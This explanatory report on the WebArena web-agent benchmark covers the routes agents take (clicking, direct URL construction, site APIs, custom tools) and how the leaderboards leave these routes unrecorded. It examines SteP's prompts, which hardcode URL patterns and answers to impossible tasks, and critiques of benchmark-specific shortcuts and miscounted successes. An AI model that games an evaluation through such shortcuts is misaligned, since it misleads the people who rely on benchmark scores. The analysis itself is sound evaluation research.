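# Unlabeled action spaces in the WebArena leaderboards

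## WebArena and the routes an agent can take through it

WebArena is a benchmark for web agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it as a set of working websites that researchers run on their own machines. The benchmark includes 812 tasks in plain English and an evaluator, a program that checks whether the agent completed each one. Developers report an agent's success rate, the percentage of tasks that the evaluator accepts as completed. Public tables rank agents by that percentage but have no column for the actions available to each agent. An agent may click through a site as a person would, go straight to a page by its address, or skip the pages and request data from the site's backend.

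### Sites, tasks and early scores

Four sites make up the core of the benchmark. An online shop with about 90,000 products and the admin portal of a store both run on Adobe's Magento software. A discussion forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit (most papers call this site "Reddit"). The fourth site is a working copy of GitLab, where programmers store and review code, and it holds 300 repositories. Zhou and colleagues added a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. The main sites come as self-contained Docker images, so a researcher can throw away a used copy and start again from the same state.

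The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, each with a few variations. In some tasks the agent has to provide information ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), in some it has to find a page ("Checkout merge requests assigned to me"), and in others it has to change something, for example by posting a question on the forum. A few are deliberately impossible, and the correct response to those is "N/A". *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists 187 tasks for the shop, 182 for the store admin portal, 180 for GitLab, 109 for the map and 106 for the forum. The remaining 48 span more than one site.

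In 2023 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample with one task from each of 170 templates. Agents have since closed most of that gap. *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported 71.2% with GPT-5. The highest score in the vendor Steel.dev's table is 74.3%, from February 2026. That score leaves out 13 tasks; over all 812 it would be about 73%.

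### Three ways to check a task

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted WebArena's evaluator for their own agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They list the evaluator's three mechanisms as `string_match`, `url_match` and `program_html`.

The string check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the two must be identical, the agent's answer must contain certain words, or GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The URL check tests the address of the page where the agent finishes. For the merge request task above, the agent has to finish on GitLab's merge request page with `?assignee_username=byteblaze` at the end of the address. The agent operates the account of the user byteblaze.

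The third check inspects the state of the site. For a task in which the agent must post a question about needing a car in New York, the evaluator finds the latest post, confirms that its URL contains `/f/nyc`, then opens it and searches the text for "a car in NYC". To find the relevant content, the evaluator may query a database, run JavaScript on a page or call the website's own API, so it too can bypass the site's pages when that is convenient.

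### The action space of 2023

An action space is the set of actions an agent may take. Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena's to imitate a keyboard and mouse, and sorted the actions into three groups.

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Element operations | click, hover, type text, press a key combination, scroll, do nothing |
| Tab operations | switch to a tab, open a new tab, close the current tab |
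| URL navigation | go to a URL, go back, go forward |

The baseline agents' prompt also includes a `stop` action, which ends the task and submits the agent's answer. The agent identifies an element to click by its position on the screen or by a number. For example, `click [1582]` clicks the button numbered 1582 in the page description.

Opening an arbitrary URL was therefore allowed from the start. The baseline prompt offers `goto [url]` alongside clicking and typing, without conditions. It points the agent to a homepage with links to the other sites, but does not forbid URLs the agent has not seen. One rule requires actions to be "valid given the current observation". In practice this restricts clicks, which need an element number that exists on the current page, but not the choice of URL. The agent also sees the current page's URL at every step, so it has many chances to work out how a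 site constructs its URLs.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, is stricter in that it limits navigation to the websites selected for the task, though an agent can still compose URLs within those sites. The paper also lists the tools that each tested agent had.

Here, a "browser-only agent" is one that acts only through browser operations: clicks, typing, scrolling, tabs and URL navigation. An agent that reaches every page by composing its URL is still browser-only, because the term excludes API calls but not shortcuts inside the browser.

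### Four routes to the same answer

Song and colleagues give an example of how much the routes can differ. The task is to find how many commits (saved changes to the code) the user SaptakS made to a GitLab repository named a11yproject.

Ordinary browsing means moving between pages through links, buttons and search boxes. In Song and colleagues' trace, the agent opened GitLab, logged in, clicked on the project, then "Repository", then "Commits", and began to scroll. Other people's commits filled the top of the list. The agent used all 15 of its steps without reaching a commit by SaptakS and concluded that there were zero.

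With direct URL construction, the agent builds a page's address from a known pattern instead of following links to it. Song and colleagues' example does not include this route, but it works well on GitLab, which puts filters in its URLs, as in the merge request address above. The commit list can be filtered by author in the same way, so an agent that knows the pattern can open a path like `/a11yproject/-/commits/main?author=SaptakS` to get a list of one person's commits. The agent still has to count them, and a person could have reached the same page with the mouse, but a single action replaces the menus and most of the scrolling.

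A site API lets a program send requests to a website's backend without using its pages. Song and colleagues' API agent needed three lines of Python to request the list of commits, parse the reply, and count the entries whose author is SaptakS. The printed code reads only one response, so it could miss some commits. Song and colleagues warn the agent in their prompt that a response may hold only the first few items, so a careful agent has to check for further pages.

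WebArena makes this route unusually easy to set up because researchers who host the sites have the source code and administrator access. *SkillWeaver* (2025) describes extracting official APIs from the documentation in that code. However, coverage varies by site. Chow and colleagues count 1,028 usable API operations on GitLab and 16 on the forum, which has no API for voting or replying. This uneven coverage is one reason to build a hybrid agent, which can mix browser actions and API calls within one task.

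The last route is a custom tool, a function that developers add to the agent's action space to bundle several steps or reach outside the browser. For the commit question, the agent might make one call to `count_commits(repository, author)` and get a number back. The call alone doesn't show whether the function scrolled through the list, opened a filtered address or contacted the API.

The shorter routes save time, and they can also determine whether an agent finishes a task when its steps are limited. Zhou and colleagues stopped their baseline agents after 30 steps.

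An agent does not always use every route available to it. On a similar task, finding the email address of the person with the most commits to a repository, Song and colleagues' hybrid agent could use the API but tried only to browse, and failed. Their API-only agent solved the task with one request. Across the benchmark, the hybrid agent mixed both kinds of action in roughly four out of five tasks. Knowing which actions an agent was designed to use is therefore not enough to identify its route in a particular run. That requires the trajectory, the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did.

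### Cases on the border

The definitions are simple enough for the commit example. Other cases take more thought.

A workable test for direct URL construction is whether the agent opens an address that had not appeared in full in anything it had observed. Copying an address from the homepage into `goto` is ordinary browsing, because a click would have done the same thing. Opening an address that no page has shown the agent is construction, whether or not the guess is right. An agent that sees `assignee_username=byteblaze` in the address bar and substitutes another name is also constructing a URL, because it learned the pattern by browsing but no link led to the new address. The test is imperfect because WebArena lets developers choose what the agent observes. Raw HTML contains the target of every link on a page, while a screenshot shows only the link's text.

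It also matters where the pattern came from. GitLab and Magento are public software, and the backbone model (the language model that chooses the actions) may have learned their address schemes in training. If so, every other agent with the same backbone has the shortcut too. Or a developer may have written the pattern into the scaffold, the code around the model, including prompts, memory, planning, observation format and tools. In that case the shortcut is engineering for one site and belongs to one agent. The trajectory shows the same `goto` either way, and both count as direct URL construction. But for comparing agents, the source of the pattern seems at least as important as the category, and usually it can only be determined from the prompt or the code.

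Even the first WebArena agents had some help from people who knew the sites. One of the worked examples in the 2023 baseline prompt includes a hint that the model can search OpenStreetMap by typing "restaurants near" followed by a place. This hint helps the model decide what to type but doesn't change the action space.

Evidence about one version of an agent may also not apply to another. The commercial version of Wang and colleagues' agent, deployed as a travel-planning service, prefers to build URL parameters directly. They describe this as an adaptation for that service, so it is not evidence about how they obtained their WebArena score.

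Tools are the hardest to classify because they can contain any of the other routes. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng et al., 2026) distinguishes tools that give direct access to a site's backend from tools that package a sequence of browser operations. Among the agents it compares, one sends requests to site APIs and two run prepared browser actions through Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code.

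Chow and colleagues show that the same tool can use either an API or a browser. Their `search_products` function takes a search phrase and returns a list of products. They describe one version that sends a request to the shop's API, and another that starts a browser in the background, opens the shop's search page and reads the products off the screen. Both return results in the same format, and the two are indistinguishable to the model that calls the function. The browser version skips the search box and goes straight to an address beginning with `/catalogsearch/result/?q=`, which the developers wrote into the function, so it is direct URL construction inside a custom tool.

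*WALT* (2025) describes a system that finds such patterns by exploring a site on its own, rather than getting them from the backbone's memory or a developer. The system works out which parts of an address control a function such as search, and turns those parts into the inputs of a tool.

It makes sense to classify a tool by what it does internally. If it contacts the backend, the agent is not browser-only, whatever the tool is called. If it only replays clicks, the agent still reaches the site only through the browser, but its action space is larger than the one Zhou and colleagues defined, so calling the agent browser-only without mentioning the tools would be misleading. Step counts are also not comparable, because one call may replace a dozen clicks.

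URLs and APIs also overlap slightly. An agent can use `goto`, which every WebArena agent had from the beginning, to open an API address in the browser and get raw data from the backend instead of a page of the site. Under the definition above, this is a site API call, but a list of the agent's permitted actions would not reveal it.

### Why the score does not reveal the route

Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose to judge agents by outcomes. Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalizes an agent that completes the task in another valid way. WebArena's reward, written r(**a**, **s**), is a function of all the agent's actions **a** and all the resulting states **s**, so in principle it could take the route into account. In practice, the checks use the agent's final answer and the state of the sites and pages, not the actions in between.

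The string check accepts a correct count of commits whether the agent scrolled for it or requested it from the API. The state check likewise tests whether a forum post exists, regardless of how the agent created it.

The URL check comes closest to detecting an agent's route, because the agent has to end on a particular page. An agent that never opens a browser fails it even when it has found the right information. Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, plans in terms of tools and doesn't need to visit the target page, so they replaced each URL check with a question about something that appears only on that page. But the URL check doesn't distinguish between routes that use a browser. An agent can pass the merge request task with a single `goto`, because the reference answer is a URL that follows a pattern. A hybrid agent can do its work through the API and open the required page at the end.

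*WebArena Verified*, a revision of the benchmark maintained by the software company ServiceNow, audited all 812 tasks and repaired faulty checks. For many tasks, it relies on a HAR file, a standard log of the browser's network requests and the responses it received. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the log includes the referer header, which names the page a request came from. This header can help distinguish a click on a link from an address the agent entered itself. The absence of a request can also be informative, because a Python script that calls an API directly leaves no trace in the browser's log.

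Chow and colleagues found that such a check can be too strict. Baya could create the requested forum post and still fail, because the evaluator checked for the specific request that the site's own form sends. They therefore did not use the network check to grade Baya.

Not every task has a network check. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* notes that tasks which only retrieve information may not need one, and the commit question is such a task.

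## What the result tables recorded

Anyone who looks up WebArena scores will probably find one of three public tables: the benchmark team's spreadsheet, ServiceNow's leaderboard, or a tracker maintained by Steel.dev, which sells cloud browsers for AI agents. None has a field for the action space. Developers and table keepers could mention it only in free text, and they rarely did. In the team's spreadsheet, one of the 41 rows has a note about API use, and Steel.dev dropped that note when it copied the row.

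### The team's spreadsheet

To add an agent to the spreadsheet, a developer leaves a comment on it or emails Shuyan Zhou, the first author of the WebArena paper, and attaches a draft of the row. A copy from November 2025 has 41 rows for the full benchmark, with scores from 0% to 68%. The newest rows are from October 2025. Steel.dev's tables from 2026 take many older entries from the spreadsheet but the newer ones from papers and project pages, so they don't show whether the team has changed its notes since.

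The columns list the date, whether the work is open, the model's size in billions of parameters, the model, the success rate, the source of the result, a link to the work, a link to trajectories, and notes. The "Model" column contains both bare models, such as `gpt-4-0613`, and complete agents, such as IBM CUGA, whose developers built a scaffold around a model that isn't listed in the row.

This layout made sense in 2023, when the WebArena team was mostly comparing models. The team labeled the archives of its own runs, listed on WebArena's resources page (2023), by model, by whether the model reasoned before acting, and by one hint in the prompt. The baselines shared an action space, so a column for it would have had the same value in every row. The values would have differed once outside developers submitted their own agents.

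The team separates some results that it considers incomparable. AutoGuide and AutoManual, which have scores only on the forum tasks, are listed in their own block below the main table. AutoManual's 65.1% would otherwise have placed third. Human performance also has its own block, with a note that people attempted only a selection of tasks. The main table still ranks agents that had different actions together.

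Since September 2024, the team has also required submissions to include raw trajectories, the closest thing in the spreadsheet to a record of an action space. Of the 41 rows, 15 date from that month or later, and 14 of those have an entry in the trajectory column. The exception, Agent Workflow Memory, dates from September 2024 and may have been submitted before the rule took effect. DeepSky's row gives the address of a different agent's trajectories, those of GBOX, apparently by mistake.

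The files are hard to interpret even when the link is correct. In *How to identify task success/failure in the released leaderboard trajectories?*, a question on GitHub, ojipadeson asked the WebArena team which field showed whether an agent had passed a task, because the raw files didn't make this obvious. The team's own archives from 2023 came with a log of passes and failures. For the revised benchmark, WebArena-Verified's *Submitting Results* lists a HAR file among the files for each task.

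### What the notes mention

Twelve of the 41 rows have a remark of some kind, and they cover a mixture of subjects:

- Three rows, all for OpenAI models, state whether the prompt included a hint about impossible tasks.
- The GUI-API Hybrid Agent, Song and colleagues' entry at 35.8%, has the note "Using both API and GUI". (GUI stands for graphical user interface, here the pages of the site.)
- SteP, at 33.5%, has the note "High-level plans are derived by human".
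- BrowserGym with GPT-4, at 23.5%, has a remark about a different observation representation, meaning the form in which the model receives the page.
- ScribeAgent's note mentions proprietary training data, and NNetNav's describes how its developers trained the model.
- WebPilot's remark is that its developers released neither code nor trajectories. The notes for OpenAI Operator and AgentSymbiotic consist of a pointer to a system card and to code.
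- Jace.AI's note directs the reader to a comment from the developer attached to the cell.

The other 29 rows have no remark, including the four with the highest scores: Claude Code with GBOX MCP, DeepSky, Narada and CUGA.

Someone explicitly marked an API entry in a note next to its score, so the claim that the leaderboard left its entries unmarked is slightly wrong. But an action-space field would have required an answer for the other 40 rows, whereas a blank note could mean that the agent was browser-only, that nobody asked, or that nobody thought the answer worth mentioning.

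AgentOccam illustrates the last two possibilities. Its developers redesigned both what the agent observes and which actions it can take. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more laborious web tasks, includes runs of AgentOccam with 8 actions, following the original implementation, and of BrowserGym with 15. BrowserGym's list includes operations for browser tabs. AgentOccam's omits those and adds planning commands that let the agent branch into alternative plans or abandon one that isn't working. The spreadsheet lists AgentOccam-Judge at 45.7% without a note, and its remark on BrowserGym concerns only observations. Neither action list includes API calls, so this difference in action space is milder than the one in Song and colleagues' row.

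SteP's note records who devised the plans but not which actions they contain. A human-written plan may consist of ordinary clicks or of addresses that its author knew in advance.

It's also unclear how much the spreadsheet's keepers chose what the notes include. Developers draft their own rows, so they may have written many of the notes too. NNetNav's looks like the developers' wording, since it includes the phrase "we use a llama 3.1 70b as the reward model". The API note may have come from Song and colleagues, who were unusually close to the benchmark because Frank Xu is an author of both their paper and the original WebArena paper. If developers decided what to disclose, the one API note shows that one team was candid, not that the keepers checked every entry and found a single API user.

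### Two rows for GPT-4

The clearest label in the spreadsheet shows whether the prompt included a hint that the agent may declare a task unachievable. The team tested its baseline agents with and without this hint, and GPT-4 has a row for each version. It scored 11.7% with the hint and 14.9% without it (Zhou and colleagues' paper gives 14.41% for their best GPT-4 agent, and the spreadsheet doesn't explain the discrepancy). The hint lowered GPT-4's score because the model declared many tasks unachievable that it could have attempted.

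The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or about 26 of the 812 tasks. It was large enough that the team published both results and explained the difference between them.

The notes were also useful for comparing models. GPT-4o has only one row, at 13.1%, with the hint. A reader who compared it with GPT-4's better result would conclude that the newer model was worse at web tasks. With the notes, the reader can compare it with GPT-4's result with the hint, 11.7%, and see that GPT-4o is ahead.

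The GPT-4 rows show how much the hint lowered the score, but no pair of rows shows the effect of the action space. Song and colleagues also tested a browsing agent, but the spreadsheet includes only their hybrid. A row for the browsing agent would have let readers see what API access added. Readers can learn from the note that there is a difference, but not how large it is.

The team clearly cared about setup differences that changed scores. It had run the hint experiment itself, so it had both scores, but for an outside agent, either the team or the developer would have had to run a comparison.

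### ServiceNow's submission form

ServiceNow's leaderboard accompanies BrowserGym, its software for running web agents on WebArena and other benchmarks. BrowserGym comes with a default list of browser commands, but developers can replace the list or let the agent write arbitrary Python code. Two agents that run in BrowserGym may therefore have quite different action spaces.

The instructions in *BrowserGym Leaderboard* require more information than the spreadsheet does. Each agent needs a README file with its model, architecture, input and output format, and training details. It also needs a separate file for each benchmark, with twelve fields. Six give the agent's name, a study number, the date, the benchmark, the score and the standard error. Four are yes-or-no fields for whether the agent is specific to the benchmark, whether its developers tuned it on the benchmark, whether they followed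 the evaluation protocol, and whether the result is reproducible. The last two are for comments and for whether the score is original or a reproduction. The leaderboard's code displays an error in place of an agent's results if any field is missing, so ServiceNow could enforce a field for the action space in the same way.

Readers can't tell whether an agent uses APIs from the existing answer on whether it is benchmark-specific. An agent that relies on the documentation of WebArena's site APIs should probably get a "Yes", but so should an agent whose developers wrote detailed browsing instructions for the same sites.

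The protocol question looks more promising, because it can record a departure from the standard setup when the submitter recognizes it as one. In a batch of results from August 2025, jaiswala, in *new-results*, answered "No" for GPT-5 on WorkArena-L1, a different benchmark, and explained in the comments that the step limit had gone up from 15 to 30. Submitters are less likely to recognize a change to the action set as a departure. BrowserGym suggests a set for each benchmark but doesn't require it, so a developer who added API calls might well believe that they had followed the protocol.

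The README's entry on input and output format is the natural place to describe an agent's actions. In February 2025, leebird submitted two agents from the company Orby AI in *orby-agent-v0*, which scored 34.7% and 36.5% on WebArena. Both READMEs mention screenshots and HTML as inputs, but neither lists the actions. Both also state that the prompts contain nothing specific to the benchmark and that Orby used the original evaluator. For the higher score, leebird entered a standard error of 0, although sampling error alone would be about 1.7 points on 812 tasks. The leaderboard's code checks that a field exists, not that its value is plausible, so a required field for the action space could also be filled with an implausible value.

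ServiceNow's documentation of its own agents is better. In December 2024, recursix (2024), in *Update results/GenericAgent-Claude-3.5-Sonnet/README.md*, replaced a one-heading README with 44 lines describing the agent. Most are settings in Python, including `action_set="bid"`. In BrowserGym, "bid" is the identifier of an element on the page, so the setting refers to actions such as clicking the element with a given number. Readers who know the software can work this out, but the ranking itself doesn't show the setting, which is in a file reached through the agent's name. The README also doesn't list the individual actions, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent can go straight to a URL.

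jaiswala reused the same settings for eight more models in August 2025. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.6% and GPT-4.1 Mini 30.7%. With the scaffold and the action setting the same, most of that gap presumably comes from the models. A comparison between either of them and an Orby agent is much less informative.

### How Steel.dev's table lost the API note

Steel.dev's tracker collects results for many benchmarks from many sources. Wilson and Hussien (2026) write in *Browser Agent Leaderboards, rebuilt* that Steel.dev has maintained the tracker since February 2025 and has reshaped it three times. They warn that even within one benchmark, rows differ in their evaluator, harness (or scaffold), number of attempts and tool access. Steel.dev's WebArena page lists the browser action space among the things that can change a score.

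The warning applies to the whole table, and readers can't tell which rows it affects. Steel.dev's May 2026 table has columns for rank, system, score, organization, notes, source and code repository. According to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, developers who want to add an agent need a publicly verifiable score, a link to its source, and a homepage or repository. They do not have to describe the agent's tools. Steel.dev is stricter about results from filtered task sets or modified graders, which it ranks as full WebArena results only if the row notes the change. The WebArena team made much the same distinction when it moved the forum-only scores into their own block.

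Steel.dev says it compares whole systems, including their tools. On that basis, it is reasonable to credit developers for API access, just as for a better prompt, and the ranking is fair as long as nobody reads it as a ranking of browsing ability. But someone choosing a system needs to know what it depends on, because an agent that needs a site's API is of little use on a site without one.

Steel.dev's *AI Agent Benchmark Results Index* omitted the API note that appeared in the team's spreadsheet. In March 2026, the index gave each result an organization, a benchmark, a label for who had reported the score, and a yes-or-no flag that apparently stood for open source. It had no notes field, and the entry appeared simply as "GUI-API Hybrid". By May the index had a notes column, but Steel.dev used it in this row to explain the mismatch between the 38.9% in the latest version of Song and colleagues'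 paper and the 35.8% still in the team's spreadsheet.

Other remarks from the spreadsheet met various fates:

| Entry | Remark in the team's spreadsheet | Note in Steel.dev's table, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-API Hybrid Agent | Uses both API and GUI | Two versions of the score |
| SteP | Humans derived the high-level plans | Source of the score; code is public |
| BrowserGym + GPT-4 | Different observation representation | Source of the score; code is public |
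| ScribeAgent + GPT-4o | Proprietary training data | Proprietary data |
| WebPilot | No code or trajectories released | No code or trajectories released |
| GPT-4, two rows | Hint present or absent | Hint present or absent |

Steel.dev mostly used its notes to explain where a score came from and whether the code was public. It kept remarks on those subjects but not the ones about APIs, human planning and observations. It made an exception for the hint, probably because the table would otherwise have had two rows called `gpt-4-0613` with only their scores to tell them apart. Steel.dev also put the hint into the names of the two systems.

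In the text of the row for Song and colleagues' agent, too, only the name still indicates API use. A reader who knows both abbreviations will understand it, and the source link leads to the paper. The name is informative only because Song and colleagues happened to name their agent after its action space. Names like DeepSky or Narada don't indicate the action space at all. "Claude Code + GBOX MCP" is a partial clue, because MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but the name doesn't show whether those tools operate a browser or bypass it.

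Steel.dev later traced CodeAct's 2.3% to another team's test of the model with a generic action space. A reader could easily assume from the name that the score came from writing code, which is how the CodeAct agent acts.

Existing fields can also be miscopied. The spreadsheet has a row at 9.36% for a 72-billion-parameter model from Patel and colleagues. In May 2026 Steel.dev listed this result as "Patel et al. + GPT-4", though the model was a version of Qwen 1.5. Steel.dev had corrected the name by November, when its table had 52 rows and a new column for the class of model. The table still had no column for the action space, but Steel.dev had added longer descriptions, and the one for Song and colleagues' agent mentions APIs again.

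By contrast, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a score of 58.9%, and one of Steel.dev's notes from May records that it browsed through the graphical interface without external tools. The notes for other agents in the table don't mention this restriction, so the table doesn't show whether they worked under it.

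## Two documented cases: site APIs and built-in URL patterns

The GUI-API Hybrid Agent and SteP are two places apart in the WebArena team's spreadsheet, at 35.8% and 33.5%. Their developers published the prompts with the papers, so readers can see each agent's actions and the instructions that came with them. The hybrid agent could send requests to the sites' APIs. SteP reached the sites only through the browser, but its developers wrote URL patterns and a good deal of site-specific advice into its prompts. Although SteP's actions are much closer to the original set, a group at Princeton University chose SteP as its example of a misleading WebArena score.

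### Where the hybrid agent got its APIs

Song and colleagues looked up each site's APIs by hand. Four of the five sites had official documentation. GitLab's covers 988 endpoints, each of which is one operation that a program can request, such as listing the commits in a project. The map has 53 endpoints from three services, which handle finding places, routes, and the underlying map data. WebArena tasks rarely need the third service. The shop and the store admin portal share Adobe's 556 endpoints for Magento, though the agent needs an administrator's token to change prices or delete products. The Magento endpoints lack some ordinary functions, such as adding a product to a wish list.

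The forum had endpoints but no documentation, so Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o the file that implements the endpoints and had it write some.

| Site | Endpoints | Song and colleagues' rating | How the agent gets the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | Short list, then details on request |
| Map | 53 | Good | Everything in the prompt |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | Short list, then details on request |
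| Store admin portal | 556 (same set) | Fair | Short list, then details on request |
| Forum | 31 | Poor | Everything in the prompt |

If a site has fewer than 100 endpoints, the agent gets the full documentation at the start of the task. GitLab's and Magento's documentation is too long for that, so Song and colleagues provide it in two stages. The prompt lists every endpoint with a short description, for example "List commits in a project". To use one, the model calls a function named `get_api_documentation`, which returns the parameters, the output format and examples. If the endpoint is the wrong one, the model can look up another. This function is itself a custom tool, but a harmless one, since it only reads documentation and never contacts the site.

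The agent is hardest to classify on the forum. The forum started with 18 endpoints, and Song and colleagues' API-only agent completed 10 of its 106 tasks (9.4%). They then wrote 13 more endpoints themselves, including one for voting on posts, trying to imitate what the real Reddit offers. The agent's score rose to 20 tasks (18.9%).

Song and colleagues present this as evidence that agents do better with better APIs, which seems right. But an endpoint that the agent's developers wrote is more like a custom tool than like GitLab's 988 endpoints, which the site itself offers. The spreadsheet's note, "Using both API and GUI", doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone with an ordinary account on a live site generally can't add endpoints to it, as researchers can when they host their own copy of a forum.

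### How it alternates between code and browser

Song and colleagues built their hybrid agent on OpenHands, an open-source platform. OpenHands already had one agent for browsing and another, based on CodeAct, for writing and running code, but none that could do both. At each step, the hybrid's backbone model, GPT-4o, can run Python code, issue browser commands or write a message in plain language. The browser commands come from BrowserGym and include `goto` as well as clicking and typing. Before each step, the model receives the browser's state, its own earlier actions and their results. It also gets an access token for the API and a browser page that is already logged in.

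The main text of the paper describes the model as free to choose between code and browser, but the prompt instructs it to try the APIs first and to browse only when no API is useful. After using an API, the model must also open a page that can confirm the result. These two instructions probably explain much of the mixing of API calls and browsing within tasks. The model did not always follow the prompt. On the task about the contributor's email address, it only browsed.

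The instruction to confirm results in the browser also gives the agent a chance of passing WebArena's URL check, which depends on the page where the agent finishes. Song and colleagues say the instruction is for verification and don't mention the URL check.

In one task from the store admin portal, the agent had to delete all negative reviews for a pair of running shorts. The API-only agent failed because it had no endpoint for retrieving or deleting reviews, and the browsing agent failed because the job took too many steps. Song and colleagues report that the hybrid agent completed the task using both API calls and page operations.

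### Why the hybrid agent has two scores

The project page and the spreadsheet both list the hybrid agent at 35.8%, while the latest version of the paper lists it at 38.9%. The entire difference comes from the forum tasks, where the agent's score is 28.3% on the project page and 51.9% in the paper. That is 25 more solved tasks, or 3.1 points on the full benchmark. Song and colleagues report the same hybrid scores in both places for GitLab, the map, the shop, the admin portal and the tasks that span several sites.

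The 13 added endpoints can't have caused the change, because the project page already includes them and the API-only agent's forum score is 18.9% in both versions. Song and colleagues give no reason for it. In both versions they describe the hybrid as the best "task-agnostic" agent, which excludes SteP because SteP's prompts draw on WebArena's own tasks. They needed that qualification with the earlier score, which was below the 36.5% their table gives for SteP.

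Whether the hybrid is fully task-agnostic is debatable. Most of the agent is, because API documentation describes a site, not the benchmark's questions about it. But Song and colleagues added the forum endpoints after seeing their API-only agent do badly on the forum tasks.

### SteP's stack of policies

Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), in *SteP*, from the company ASAPP and Cornell University, divide the work among "policies". Each policy is a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as finding an order. The agent keeps its active policies in a stack, which the paper writes as ⟨π₀|π₁|…|πᵢ⟩. The last policy, πᵢ, is in control, and at each step it does one of three things:

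- It acts on the page, for example by clicking. The stack stays the same, and πᵢ adds the action, its reason and the resulting page to its own history.
- It calls another policy. The stack grows to ⟨π₀|π₁|…|πᵢ|πᵢ₊₁⟩, and the new policy starts with an empty history.
- It finishes and hands back a result. The stack shrinks to ⟨π₀|π₁|…|πᵢ₋₁⟩, and the result goes into the history of πᵢ₋₁.

Only the first of these acts on the website. A policy can also call a copy of itself. To find all of a person's commits across every repository, a search policy goes through the repositories and calls a second search policy to go through the commits in each one.

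For WebArena, Sodhi and colleagues wrote 14 policies: four for GitLab, three each for the shop and the admin portal, and two each for the forum and the map. They chose the subtasks by grouping the benchmark's task templates by function. By their count, the policies cover at least 50 of 170 templates, and `search_order` applies to 30 tasks.

Two of the policies contain URL patterns. `find_user`, which opens a forum member's page, instructs the model to add `/user/user_name` to the site's base URL, with the right name filled in, and open the result with `goto`. `list_products` has several patterns for the shop. To sort products by price, the model must add `?product_list_order=price` to the current URL. Also adding `&product_list_dir=desc` puts the most expensive first, and `?price=0-25` limits the list to products under $25.

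This is direct URL construction with patterns supplied by the developers. The `goto` action was already in WebArena's original action space. SteP adds a `note` command, which the model uses to record something for later, and calls to policies. A policy call resembles a custom tool in that one name stands for several steps, but it invokes another prompt rather than prepared code. The model still chooses every click, and the clicks still reach the site through the browser. SteP is therefore a browser-only agent, with instructions that contain unusually detailed information about the sites.

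Most of those instructions concern clicking. To find a product's reviews in the admin portal, the model must open Reports, choose the list by product, and type the first word of the product's name into a particular search box. To find an order, it must use the Filter button, not the search bar. Some instructions also specify the answer. If the model finds no spending on the given date, it should reply "$0", which matters when an evaluator compares strings.

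The policy for orders also includes a rule that the model should reply "N/A" when the task is to change the delivery address on an order, because the change isn't possible. Song and colleagues quote such a task as a typical example from the shop, and "N/A" is WebArena's expected response to impossible tasks. Sodhi and colleagues appear to have written the answer to these tasks into the prompt.

### SteP's three scores

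Published accuracy figures for SteP are 33.5%, 35.8% and 36.5%. In the Princeton study *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reported the 35.8% figure, which dates from July 2024, when SteP was the top agent on the leaderboard (the hybrid agent's later entry has the same score by coincidence). They also examined SteP's logs and found three problems.

SteP's paper covers 804 tasks because Sodhi and colleagues left out eight of the 812, for reasons that Kapoor and colleagues couldn't determine. The logs also recorded some failed tasks as successes. The forum limits how often a user may post, which affected 30 of the 129 tasks that involve the forum.

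The last two problems could occur together. In one log, the agent had to ask on a Pittsburgh forum where new drivers could practice. It filled in the form, but the forum refused the post because the account had posted too often. The agent gave up and answered "N/A", yet the log records a success. So the posting limit could make an agent fail a task that it had done correctly, and a faulty evaluation could then mark the task as a success.

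ASAPP Research's *SteP* (2023), the agent's code repository, reports the lowest score, 33.5% on all 812 tasks, from a later run with a newer GPT-4 Turbo model and WebArena's code as of May 29, 2024. ASAPP warns that the forum allows only three posts an hour and advises waiting 21 minutes before each forum task, which adds up to about 37 hours for 106 tasks. Kapoor and colleagues thank two of SteP's authors for comments on a draft, so their findings may be why ASAPP repeated the run.

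The current version of SteP's paper reports the new score, 33.5%, but still refers to the old number of tasks, 804. Its results by site match those in the repository and add up to 272 completed tasks, which is 33.5% of 812 and 33.8% of 804. The 804 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The highest score, 36.5%, is in Song and colleagues' table of other agents, and they don't say where they got it. It is more than a rounding difference. Converted into tasks, their figures compare with ASAPP's later run as follows:

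| Site | Tasks | Completed, as listed by Song and colleagues | Completed in ASAPP Research's later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 58 | 57 |
| Forum | 106 | 61 | 63 |
| Shop | 187 | 95 | 69 |
| Store admin portal | 182 | 43 | 44 |
| Map | 109 | 34 | 33 |
| More than one site | 48 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 812 | 296 (36.5%) | 272 (33.5%) |

The shop accounts for the whole drop. On every other site the two sets of results differ by one or two tasks, which suggests that something changed in how the shop tasks ran or how the evaluator judged them. Neither source explains it. Oddly, the posting limit doesn't seem to have mattered much to the total, since the forum results are almost the same. (It is also a possible reason for the jump in the hybrid agent's forum score, but that is a guess.)

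These differences are large enough to change which agent ranks higher. SteP's score of 36.5% is above the hybrid's 35.8%, but its score of 33.5% is below both of the hybrid's scores.

### The criticism in *AI Agents That Matter*

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is useful if it indicates how well an agent would do on real tasks, and that it stops doing so when the agent uses a shortcut that works only on the benchmark. They consider agent benchmarks especially vulnerable because they are small and because developers can program knowledge of the test tasks directly into an agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks.

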